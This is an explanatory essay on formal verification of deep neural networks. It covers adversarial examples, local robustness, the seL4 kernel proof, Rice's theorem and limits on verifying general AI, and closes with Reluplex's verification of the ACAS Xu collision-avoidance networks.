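# Formal verification of deep neural networks: is the difficulty a design fault, and how have the methods fared?

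## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network meets a precise requirement for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Such proofs are hard to get, and engineers disagree about whether that difficulty is a sign of bad design. Some hold that a good engineer builds a system so that its correctness can feasibly be proved, and that deep neural networks fail this standard. Others attribute the difficulty to the tasks that networks perform, or to mathematics that no design can avoid.

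### Networks and training

A feed-forward neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU is on when it lets its input through and off when it returns zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

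Here is a network small enough to check by hand, with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

p(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The first layer computes x and x − 0.5. The last layer multiplies the two ReLU outputs by 1 and −2 and adds them. For x below 0, both ReLUs are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first is on, and the output is x. Above 0.5, both are on, and the output is x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. Over the range from −1 to 1, the graph is flat until x = 0 and then forms a tent with a peak of 0.5 at x = 0.5.

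A person picked the weights of this network, but real networks get theirs from training, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes as a search. The search begins with random weights and a set of examples paired with correct answers, such as labelled photographs. A loss function measures how bad the network's answers are. The training algorithm, gradient descent, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, say that people commonly see networks as programs that emerge from data, without direct human guidance on how to compute.

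Proofs about ordinary programs tend to follow the program's construction. Albarghouthi gives the example of Alan Turing's 1949 proof about a routine for computing factorials. Turing broke the routine into single instructions, proved a small result about each, and joined the results together. A verifier can also go through a neural network operation by operation, but trained weights come with no explanation of their purpose, and nobody can explain why the network as a whole should work.

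Feed-forward networks are in one respect easier to analyse than ordinary software, because they always finish running. A program may contain a loop that runs for an unpredictable number of steps, but a feed-forward network has no loops, only a fixed list of multiplications, additions and ReLUs.

### What there is to prove

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do for every input in a stated set. Albarghouthi writes specifications in two parts, a precondition that picks out the inputs and a postcondition that the outputs must satisfy. For the tent network, the precondition could be that x lies between −1 and 1, and the postcondition that p(x) ≤ 0.6. The network meets this specification because the highest value of p(x) is 0.5.

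Testing is weaker than verification. A test checks only one input, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, and doesn't show whether the requirement holds for the rest of the set. Suppose the requirement were p(x) ≤ 0.4, which fails only for x between 0.4 and 0.6, a tenth of the range. An engineer who tried −1, −0.5, 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would see no output above 0.25 and might conclude that the requirement holds. With a single input variable, a finer grid soon exposes the problem. But a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 input variables, and trying just two brightness values for each pixel would take 2^784 tests, a number with 237 digits.

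Turing could state exactly what his routine had to compute because mathematics already had a definition of the factorial, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi calls full correctness an unrealistic goal for deep learning for this reason, and adds that people use deep learning on such tasks precisely because they cannot define them mathematically. This counts against the simplest version of the design complaint. A fully commented cat recogniser written by hand could not be proved correct either, since there would still be no definition of correctness to check it against.

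Engineers can often write down part of what they want. For example, a robot's controller must not choose "right" when there is an obstacle to the robot's right. Choosing such properties takes knowledge of the application, and a list of them may still miss something important. Some in the field, including Albarghouthi, think specification is harder than verification.

### Adversarial examples

The property that researchers have studied most grew out of a discovery about image classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. In symbols, for an image x and a target label l, they looked for the shortest change r such that

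f(x + r) = l

where f is the classifier and x + r must still be a valid image. Finding the very shortest r is hard, so they settled for an approximate search, which turned out to be quite enough. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, gave the label "ostrich" to a whole series of altered photographs that look the same as the originals to a human eye. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

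Inputs of this kind are called adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues made one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Many of the examples also fooled other networks, including ones trained on entirely separate data, so an accident in one training run cannot explain them.

Random testing can be misleading. In one comparison, they added random noise to handwritten digits until the digits were hardly readable, and the network still labeled about half of them correctly. Deliberate changes roughly one sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero.

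Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a single weighted sum. Let the sum have n inputs, with weights of average size m. Now move every input by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each term grows by ε times the size of its weight, so the whole sum grows by

ε · m · n

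No single input moves by more than ε, but the total effect grows with the number of inputs. For a digit with 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the sum moves by 196 times the average size of a weight. In a larger photograph, a much smaller ε has the same effect. Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel value in a photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and this changed the label given by GoogLeNet, another image classifier.

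If this explanation is right, depth does not cause the vulnerability, and Goodfellow and colleagues had evidence for that. They trained a logistic regression model, which is one weighted sum with no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary test images and on 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25. They call criticism of deep networks for this vulnerability "somewhat misguided", because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists such changes, while a shallow linear model cannot. They also observe that standard training does not require this resistance, because it optimizes for correct answers on the training examples and places no constraint on the images in between.

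That last point gives some support to the charge of a design fault, since engineers choose what training rewards. But the existence of a resistant network does not mean that training will find it, as Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out, and researchers have been looking for a long time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) still describes deep networks as vulnerable to adversarial changes, and theorists continue to work on why, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

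### Local robustness

Adversarial examples gave the field something it could specify. A classifier is locally robust at an example x₀ with correct label y₀ if its answer is y₀ for every input x that satisfies

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation radius, the maximum distance an input may move from the original. This property is attractive because it can be specified without a formal definition of a cat, which we don't have. The specification needs only one picture that a person has already labelled and the assumption that a tiny change to the picture does not change which animal it shows.

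The double bars stand for a distance, commonly L∞ or L2. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If one pixel changes by 1 and another by 2, the L∞ distance is 2 and the L2 distance is √5, about 2.24.

The choice of distance measure determines which changes a guarantee covers. Brightening all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 produces an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white produces a distance of 1 under both measures. So a guarantee at L∞ radius 0.1 covers the first change but not the second, and a guarantee at L2 radius 1 does the reverse. Researchers often write L∞ radii as fractions of 255, because an 8-bit image stores brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. A radius of 2/255, which Kaulen and colleagues use for one of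 their comparisons, lets the brightness of every pixel change by up to two of those steps.

Local robustness covers only small regions around known examples. A designer would rather know that the network is robust around every image it will meet in use, but, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain, there is usually no mathematical description of those images. Robustness around all possible inputs, or global robustness, can be specified, but according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the verifiers for it cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can. Researchers therefore estimate it by checking local robustness at a sample of inputs.

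Robustness alone is also very easy to achieve. A network that answers "cat" to everything is robust at any radius around every picture of a cat, but it is useless as a classifier. Researchers therefore report two figures. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated radius.

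Suppose a network classifies 90 out of 100 test images correctly. An attack program finds adversarial examples for 25 of the 90, and a verifier proves another 50 robust. The remaining 15 are unresolved. The verifier proved nothing about them, and the attack's failure doesn't show that they are robust, because attacks are heuristic searches and, as Kaulen and colleagues warn, can miss adversarial inputs. Standard accuracy is 90% and certified accuracy is 50%, while the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is between 50% and 65%. Certified accuracy can therefore be low because the network is fragile or because the verifier failed to prove that robust images are robust.

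### A proof that fails on a true property

The tent network shows how a verifier can fall short. The task is to prove that p(x) ≤ 0.6 for every x between −1 and 1, and the cheapest method is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each operation:

- x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
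- Multiplying by −2 turns [0, 0.5] into [−1, 0].
- Adding [0, 1] and [−1, 0] gives [−1, 1].

The resulting bound is p(x) ≤ 1, which is correct but unhelpful. To reach 1, the first term would have to be at its maximum while the second was zero, but the first condition requires x = 1 and the second requires x ≤ 0.5. Interval arithmetic misses this conflict because it keeps only the end points of each term's range, and so treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. Albarghouthi gives a simpler example: for x between 0 and 1, the sum x + (−x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic bounds it only by [−1, 1]. In a deep network, the looseness of one layer's bounds carries into the next, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the bounds widen rapidly with depth.

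The failure comes from how the ReLUs are arranged, not from the function p. Interval arithmetic can prove the property for another arrangement that computes exactly the same function, which is a small argument for building networks with the proof in mind.

A requirement that a method fails to prove may still be true. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 on p(x), so it can prove neither p(x) ≤ 0.6, which is true, nor p(x) ≤ 0.4, which is false. Showing that the second is false takes a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement, such as x = 0.5. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive attempt.

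A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property. Interval arithmetic is sound because its intervals contain every value the network can produce. A complete verifier, given enough time, settles every question it accepts. Interval arithmetic is not complete, because its intervals often include values the network can't produce, and so it can fail to prove a property that is true.

One way to get completeness is to check every combination of ReLUs being on or off. Once each ReLU's state is fixed, the network computes only weighted sums, and its highest value is easy to find. The tent network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations. The one with the first off and the second on is impossible, because x would have to be both at most 0 and at least 0.5. The highest values in the other three are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which proves the property.

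Each additional ReLU whose state is uncertain can double the number of combinations, so ten give up to 1,024 and fifty give up to about a million billion. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, for every input in the region adds no cases, which is one reason small radii are easier than large ones. Practical verifiers avoid listing all the combinations by bounding ReLUs with straight lines (linear relaxation) and splitting into cases only where those bounds are too loose. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues report that verifiers often cannot settle hard properties within a reasonable computing budget.

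Verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But this theorem concerns the worst case over all networks, while an engineer needs a proof about only one network and has some control over its design.

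## Software designed to be proved correct, and the argument drawn from it

Engineers of conventional software have used that control over design to make proofs possible. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that a research group in Sydney proved correct in 2009. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the machine.

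### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel. It provides only basic services, such as switching between programs, passing messages and controlling access to memory, and it leaves device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, give its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They proved functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves in a way that a much simpler specification allows.

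Their proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next, shows how they differ:

- The abstract specification permits any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread.
- The executable specification fixes a rule: search the queues from the highest priority to the lowest and take the first thread that is ready.
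- The C code carries out that search with pointers and arrays.

One description refines another if every step it allows matches a step the other allows. Klein and colleagues proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code never does anything the abstract specification rules out. They also proved that the kernel never crashes, never follows a null pointer and always finishes a system call, which is a program's request to the kernel. The proof holds for any program that runs on the kernel, because the team modelled user programs as able to do anything, whether through error or malice.

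Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that stay true from one kernel operation to the next. For example, if the kernel keeps its waiting threads in a doubly linked list, each thread's back link must point to the thread before it. A stray write anywhere in the kernel could corrupt the list, so the team had to check more than the code that edits it. They proved more than 150 invariants, most of which depend on one another.

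Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 were specific to seL4. The proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C, and *Proof Statistics*, a page on the Trustworthy Systems research group's website, gives its printed length as roughly 3,500 pages. Klein and colleagues expected that a new kernel built and proved by the same methods would take about 8 person-years, twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel with no proof. They also compare the cost favourably with that of conventional security certification, but the size of the advantage is unclear because their paper puts certification at $10,000 per line of code and the group's website puts it at $1,000.

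The team designed the kernel with the proof in mind. If interrupts could occur at any point in the kernel's work, the team would have had to prove that an interruption at each point did no harm. They therefore kept interrupts switched off during almost all kernel operations. Only long operations, such as deleting an object, check for waiting interrupts. If there is one, the kernel stops the operation, handles the interrupt and then restarts the operation.

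The verified kernel runs on a single processor, since proofs about parallel programs are much harder. Its programmers gave up several features of C, including goto statements and calls through function pointers. They first wrote a working prototype in Haskell, which a tool could translate directly into the theorem prover's language, and then rewrote it by hand in C for speed.

All this slowed the kernel very little. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel on the same hardware. The 224-cycle figure came from an optimized path through the code that the team had not yet verified in 2009. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported a proof for it in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*.

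In the 2009 proof, the team assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and 1,200 lines of start-up code worked correctly. Their later paper includes a proof that the compiled program correctly implements the C code, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct.

### Program and proof together

The principle behind seL4 is much older than the kernel. In 1969, Tony Hoare published a logic for proving properties of programs, based on preconditions and postconditions of the kind that people now write for neural networks. Edsger Dijkstra argued in his 1972 Turing Award lecture that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, so that the requirements of the proof shape the program, instead of looking for a proof after the program is written.

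Klein and colleagues found that this discipline repeatedly improved their design because it made them look for the simplest way of doing each thing. *Design, Implement and Verify*, an essay from an online forum, applies the same principle to AI. It argues that there is no point in producing an opaque system by brute-force optimization and then trying to find a way to verify it.

The full argument against neural networks has five steps:

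1. No single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves safely. This follows from Rice's theorem.
2. A proof about one particular program may still be possible.
3. Engineers decide which program to build, so they can choose one that they are able to prove safe.
4. If they cannot prove a finished system safe, that is evidence that they designed it badly.
5. Nobody chose the weights of a trained neural network with a proof in mind, so deep networks are badly designed.

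### What Rice's theorem rules out

Imagine a checker that takes any program and decides whether it will ever do something unsafe. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops, and a perfect safety checker would give us such a procedure. Take any program Q that does nothing unsafe itself, and write a new program with two instructions:

1. Run Q.
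2. Do something unsafe.

The new program reaches its second instruction only if Q stops. A checker that could check the new program would therefore determine whether Q stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every Q. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. His theorem does not apply to properties of the program's text, such as its length.

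It is still possible to prove things about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Rice's theorem means that no verifier can be both sound and complete for all programs, but one that sometimes returns "don't know" can still be sound for all of them.

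Alfonseca and colleagues had argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI because it might run any program. CSER replied that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. seL4 suggests a further answer, because the proof about the kernel holds for whatever programs its users load, even though nobody has a general method for deciding whether those programs will stop. Similarly, the maker of a programmable calculator cannot predict what every user's program will do, but could prove that the reset button always works.

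Rice's theorem does not explain why neural networks are hard to verify either. A trained feed-forward network is one fixed program that always finishes. Computers store its inputs with limited precision, so the number of possible inputs is finite, and in principle a machine could try them all. Nobody will ever run that check, even for small images, because it needs too much computation, which is also the obstacle in the NP-completeness result. A better method or an easier network can reduce the computation needed, which would not help if the problem were undecidable.

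### From a missing proof to a bad design

The first three steps of the argument hold up well for software that has a specification. The inference from a missing proof to a bad design is harder to justify, because proofs fail for other reasons too. In the late 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix. According to Klein and colleagues, they completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs in five person-years. Theorem provers were so rudimentary that even pointers, which every kernel uses, caused large problems. The other 80% of the proofs were left unfinished at least as much because of the tools of the time as because of the kernel's design.

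A critic of neural networks therefore has to point to something in the networks themselves that would make a proof hard for anyone. Boiten, a professor of cyber security who spent his first 20 years of research on formal methods, does this in *Does current AI represent a dead end*. His central concept is compositionality. A system is compositional if people can understand it from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Engineers can then build, check and reuse each part separately.

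seL4 is compositional in this sense. Its proof breaks down function by function, and the executable specification gave the team a halfway point between the abstract description and the C code. Boiten finds nothing like this in large neural networks. Their internal structure has no meaningful relation to their function, there are no intermediate descriptions, and the whole network takes part in every computation. When engineers correct an error by retraining, the effects are not confined to one place, so the correction may introduce new errors that are hard to find. He concludes that professionals should avoid such systems in any serious application.

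Interval arithmetic can prove a property for a whole range of inputs at once, so Boiten overstates his case when he says that testing the whole system is the only form of verification available. But he is right that a network's layers have no purposes that a person could write down and check separately. In seL4, by contrast, the team could say what each function was supposed to do before they proved that it did it.

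In ordinary training, nobody chooses the weights with a proof in mind. But engineers choose the network's architecture and loss function, and they can choose a loss that rewards networks for being easy to verify. They would then be loosely following Dijkstra's advice, because the search for weights and the search for a proof would happen together.

*Design, Implement and Verify* also goes too far when it claims that nobody can verify an opaque system after the fact. A reader commented on the essay that researchers have worked out how many kinds of malicious software operate, although nobody wrote it to help them. The reader also pointed out that a big neural network, unlike an arbitrary program, has plenty of structure that a verifier could use.

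### Does it matter that a system is unproved?

An unproved system may still be safe. The tent network met its requirement before anyone proved that it did, and a proof would not have changed its outputs. In practice, people usually accept a program because it has long worked reliably where they need it.

The history of seL4 shows how many defects can go unnoticed in use. Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, several student projects had used the kernel, and other programmers were adapting it to a second type of processor. This work uncovered 16 defects, and the verification then uncovered another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but many of these could still crash the kernel or open a security hole. A system without a proof may still be safe, but a good record does not show that it is, especially if someone may look for inputs on which it fails.

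### What a proof cannot provide

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program proofs would never play the role in software engineering that proofs play in mathematics. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem, they said, because other people read the proof, discuss it and build on it, and nobody would do that with a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program. They also denied that success with small textbook algorithms would carry over to production software, with its patches, special cases, user interfaces and error messages. They predicted that no verifier would ever report that a real-life program was correct. If one did, they feared that designers would trust it too much and leave out provisions for handling failure.

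seL4 is a counterexample to the prediction, though a small and carefully prepared one. Nobody has to check its 200,000 lines of proof by eye, because a short, simple program can check them independently. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, agree that people develop proofs and programs together, as a community, but see no conflict between this and formal verification. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, later reported that a colleague of Harry Lewis, who was editing a collection of classic papers, had accused the 1979 paper of "polemical overreach".

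De Millo and his co-authors also thought that constant change would make program proofs hard to justify, and the seL4 figures partly support them. The seL4 team once added a new way for programs to reply to messages. The change affected less than 5% of the code, but it invalidated facts that many other parts of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. Retraining a neural network can change every weight at once, so a proof that took people years to write would be of little use. The network's owners need a verifier that can redo the proof automatically.

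A different criticism is that a proof does not test the model of the world on which a program is based. On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack after its radar picked up reflections from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof would have exposed the problem. A proof shows that a program agrees with its specification, but people base both on the same model, and in this case the designers' model did not allow for the moon.

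Even a simple specification can fail to express what its author wants. Smith imagines a programmer who needs to split a number C into two factors and specifies that

A × B = C

The programmer proves that the program meets this specification, then runs it on 14 and expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14. If the programmer adds that neither factor may be 1, the answer −1 and −14 still meets the specification. Ordinary objects are even harder to specify. A contract for a refrigerator might require a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, but the buyer would not accept a plastic bag at that temperature. Smith wanted computer scientists to stop calling such proofs "correctness" proofs and to speak of "relative consistency" between two descriptions.

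Supporters of verification largely accept this. Klein and colleagues grant that their specification may describe behaviour that users do not want, but it is a third the size of the C code and uses simpler concepts, so mistakes in it are easier to find. Omohundro's *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) warns that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and would at first severely restrict the environments in which autonomous systems operate.

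Smith's criticism applies to all software, so it doesn't defend neural networks in particular. It does show why a kernel is well suited to proof. A kernel deals with memory, registers and messages, which people designed and documented, whereas an image classifier has to deal with streets, animals and faces, and nobody has a complete description of those.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

Face recognition, like cat recognition, has no mathematical definition of correctness. The argument that engineers should have chosen a program that could be proved correct fails if no such program existed. Boiten himself observes that people working on image analysis have been notably unable to give computers an explicit model of what they know, which is why the systems learn from examples.

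A critic can still ask engineers to prove a weaker property, such as local robustness, or to give the network a smaller role. Boiten accepts neural networks as components of larger systems if something else can reliably detect and manage their errors. He also accepts them for weather prediction, where people never expected certainty.

Whether these answers are enough depends on the alternatives. If no handwritten program can recognize faces well, rejecting the network means doing without automatic face recognition. That may be right for a police force that would arrest people based on the result, but it would be odd for someone sorting holiday photographs. The disagreement is then about where people should use the system, and calling it badly designed does not settle that.

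### Claims that general AI is unverifiable

Some recent papers claim that there are mathematical limits to trustworthy or verifiable AI. If they showed that no advanced AI could have a proof of safety, it would make little sense to blame designers for lacking one. Their results depend heavily on their definitions.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that an AI system cannot have all of the following properties:

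- It is accurate, which means that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust it, which means that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, which means that it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of the proof, the AI system, A, judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G with two inputs: a program P and a record of A's computation when it judged P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always stops, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different answer from P's. Otherwise G stops at once.

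If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs only programs that A has correctly approved. But an accurate A can never approve G. If it did, someone could give G a copy of itself and the record of that approval, and G would have to return an answer different from its own, which is impossible. A therefore has to withhold approval, even though anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that G always stops.

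This limits what an AI can establish about a program that refers back to that same AI, but not what engineers can prove about the AI. Panigrahy and Sharan even allow that people might trust the AI because they have a mathematical proof of its accuracy. Their definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. They acknowledge that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

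Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes the broader claim that a system cannot be both fully general and certifiably safe over time. For fixed systems, the paper defines a universal verifier as an algorithm that decides whether an arbitrary program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out. Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting the problem to finite machines does not help, because no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite machines. But the paper concedes that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed finite machine, though the search may take far too long. An engineer with a finished system has to answer the question only for that system.

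The rest of the argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under certain conditions on the rewriting rule, no algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can receive lasting certification.

That conclusion does not follow, and a small example shows why. Let "safe" mean that a program gives an answer to every input, and let the rewriting rule work like this:

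- If the old version answers with an even number, the new version answers with that number plus two.
- If the old version answers with an odd number or never answers, the new version never answers.

This rule meets the conditions of the theorem, so no algorithm can decide for every starting program whether one rewrite will preserve safety. But if the starting program answers 0 to every input, its successors answer 2, then 4, then 6, and so on for ever. Every version is easy to prove safe, even though the behaviour never stops changing, because adding two to an even number always gives an even number. The proof works because the designer picked a suitable starting program, as the design argument recommends. The theorem is still a warning to anyone who would let a system rewrite itself without restriction and expect a general-purpose checker to catch every dangerous change.

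### Three meanings of "poor design"

People who call an unprovable system badly designed may be making any of three claims, and each calls for different evidence:

- **A provable design would do the job just as well.** If this is true, the unprovable system has little to recommend it except that it was cheaper to build. seL4 comes close to supporting this claim for kernels, since it was nearly as fast as its best rivals, although the proof took about nine times as much work as the kernel.
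- **A provable design would do the job less well.** It might be slower or less accurate, or handle fewer situations. The unprovable system may then be the better choice, depending on the size of the loss and the harm that a failure could cause.
- **No provable design could do the job at all.** The engineers' real decision was then to automate the task, and the criticism should be aimed at that decision.

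Klein and colleagues report that the simplifications the UCLA team made for the sake of proof slowed their kernel by a factor of ten. Thirty years later, with better tools, the loss had almost disappeared. A provable neural network that performs badly today may likewise do so because of the current state of the methods. Showing that no provable design could ever do a task would take much stronger evidence than repeated failures.

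## Aircraft collision avoidance: small networks verified after training

Collision avoidance for drones is a good test of the design argument because engineers trained neural networks to replace something simpler, a table of precomputed answers. The system, ACAS Xu, is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It advises the drone whether to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes near.

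### The table and the networks

The developers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice for many encounters in advance and stored it in a lookup table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts the table at over 2 GB, while Pagetti (2023), in a presentation on certifying the system, gives 4 GB. The table's size raised concern because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. The networks trained to imitate the table take up less than 3 MB, roughly a thousandth of either figure.

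There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated. Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50, and takes five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
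- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Unlike a cat recogniser, these networks can be checked against a reference, the table they are supposed to reproduce. But the table has a finite number of entries, and the networks also give answers for all the values in between. Earlier certification work on the system relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not cover all those values.

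Proofs about networks of this size were new in 2017. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella had tried to verify networks with smooth activation functions. They replaced each smooth curve with straight pieces and gave the result to a general-purpose solver. If the solver found a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they used smaller pieces and tried again. According to Katz and colleagues, this worked only for networks with at most 20 hidden nodes.

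### How Reluplex works

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems with only linear equations and limits on the variables. Simplex keeps the equations true and adjusts the variables until all of them are within their limits. If a variable is outside its limits and no permitted adjustment can bring it closer, the problem has no solution.

The weighted sums in a neural network are linear equations, but ReLUs are not. Katz and colleagues therefore represent each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allow the pair to violate the ReLU function. The solver looks for an input that breaks the requirement. It first brings all variables within their limits, then repairs the pairs that violate the ReLU function, and repeats this until it finds such an input or shows that none exists.

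The tent network, p(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), is small enough to follow by hand. Let a and b be the outputs of its two ReLUs, so that the network's output is a − 2b. To refute the false requirement p(x) ≤ 0.4, the solver can look for an output of at least 0.45:

1. Start with x, a and b all at 0. The output is 0, which is too low.
2. Raise a to 0.45. The output is now high enough, but the first ReLU has an input of 0 and an output of 0.45, which is wrong.
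3. Repair it by raising x to 0.45. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.05, which agrees with b = 0. Everything fits, so x = 0.45 is a counterexample.

For the true requirement p(x) ≤ 0.6, the solver looks for an output of at least 0.6, and the repairs fail. Raising a and x to 0.6 gives the second ReLU an input of 0.1, so b has to rise to 0.1 and the output drops to 0.4. Raising a and x to 0.8 to make up for this pushes b to 0.3, and the output drops further, to 0.2. At some point the solver gives up on repairs and splits the problem into two cases:

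- If the second ReLU is off, then x is at most 0.5 and b is 0. The output equals a, which is at most 0.5.
- If the second ReLU is on, then x is at least 0.5, so the first ReLU must be on too. The output is 1 − x, which is again at most 0.5.

Neither case allows 0.6, so the requirement holds. The solver split on only one of the two ReLUs, because the resulting limits determined whether the other was active or inactive.

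This saving matters because trying every on/off combination of 300 ReLUs would mean checking 2^300 cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, and they found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. They also compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. The best of the five solvers answered three questions, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

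### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that the networks should have. The third is that the network will not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. More exactly, the property covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder. The solver took just under eight hours in total to prove the property for all 42 networks to which it applied.

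| Property, in brief | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23.0 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 3.5 |
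| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | unfinished for 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | refuted for 1 | 11.1 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 | 27.7 |
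| 10. Intruder far away, in a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 5.5 |

The attempts produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and 5 were unfinished. The proofs and counterexamples took about ten days of computing in total. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and concede that rounding errors could in principle make a result wrong.

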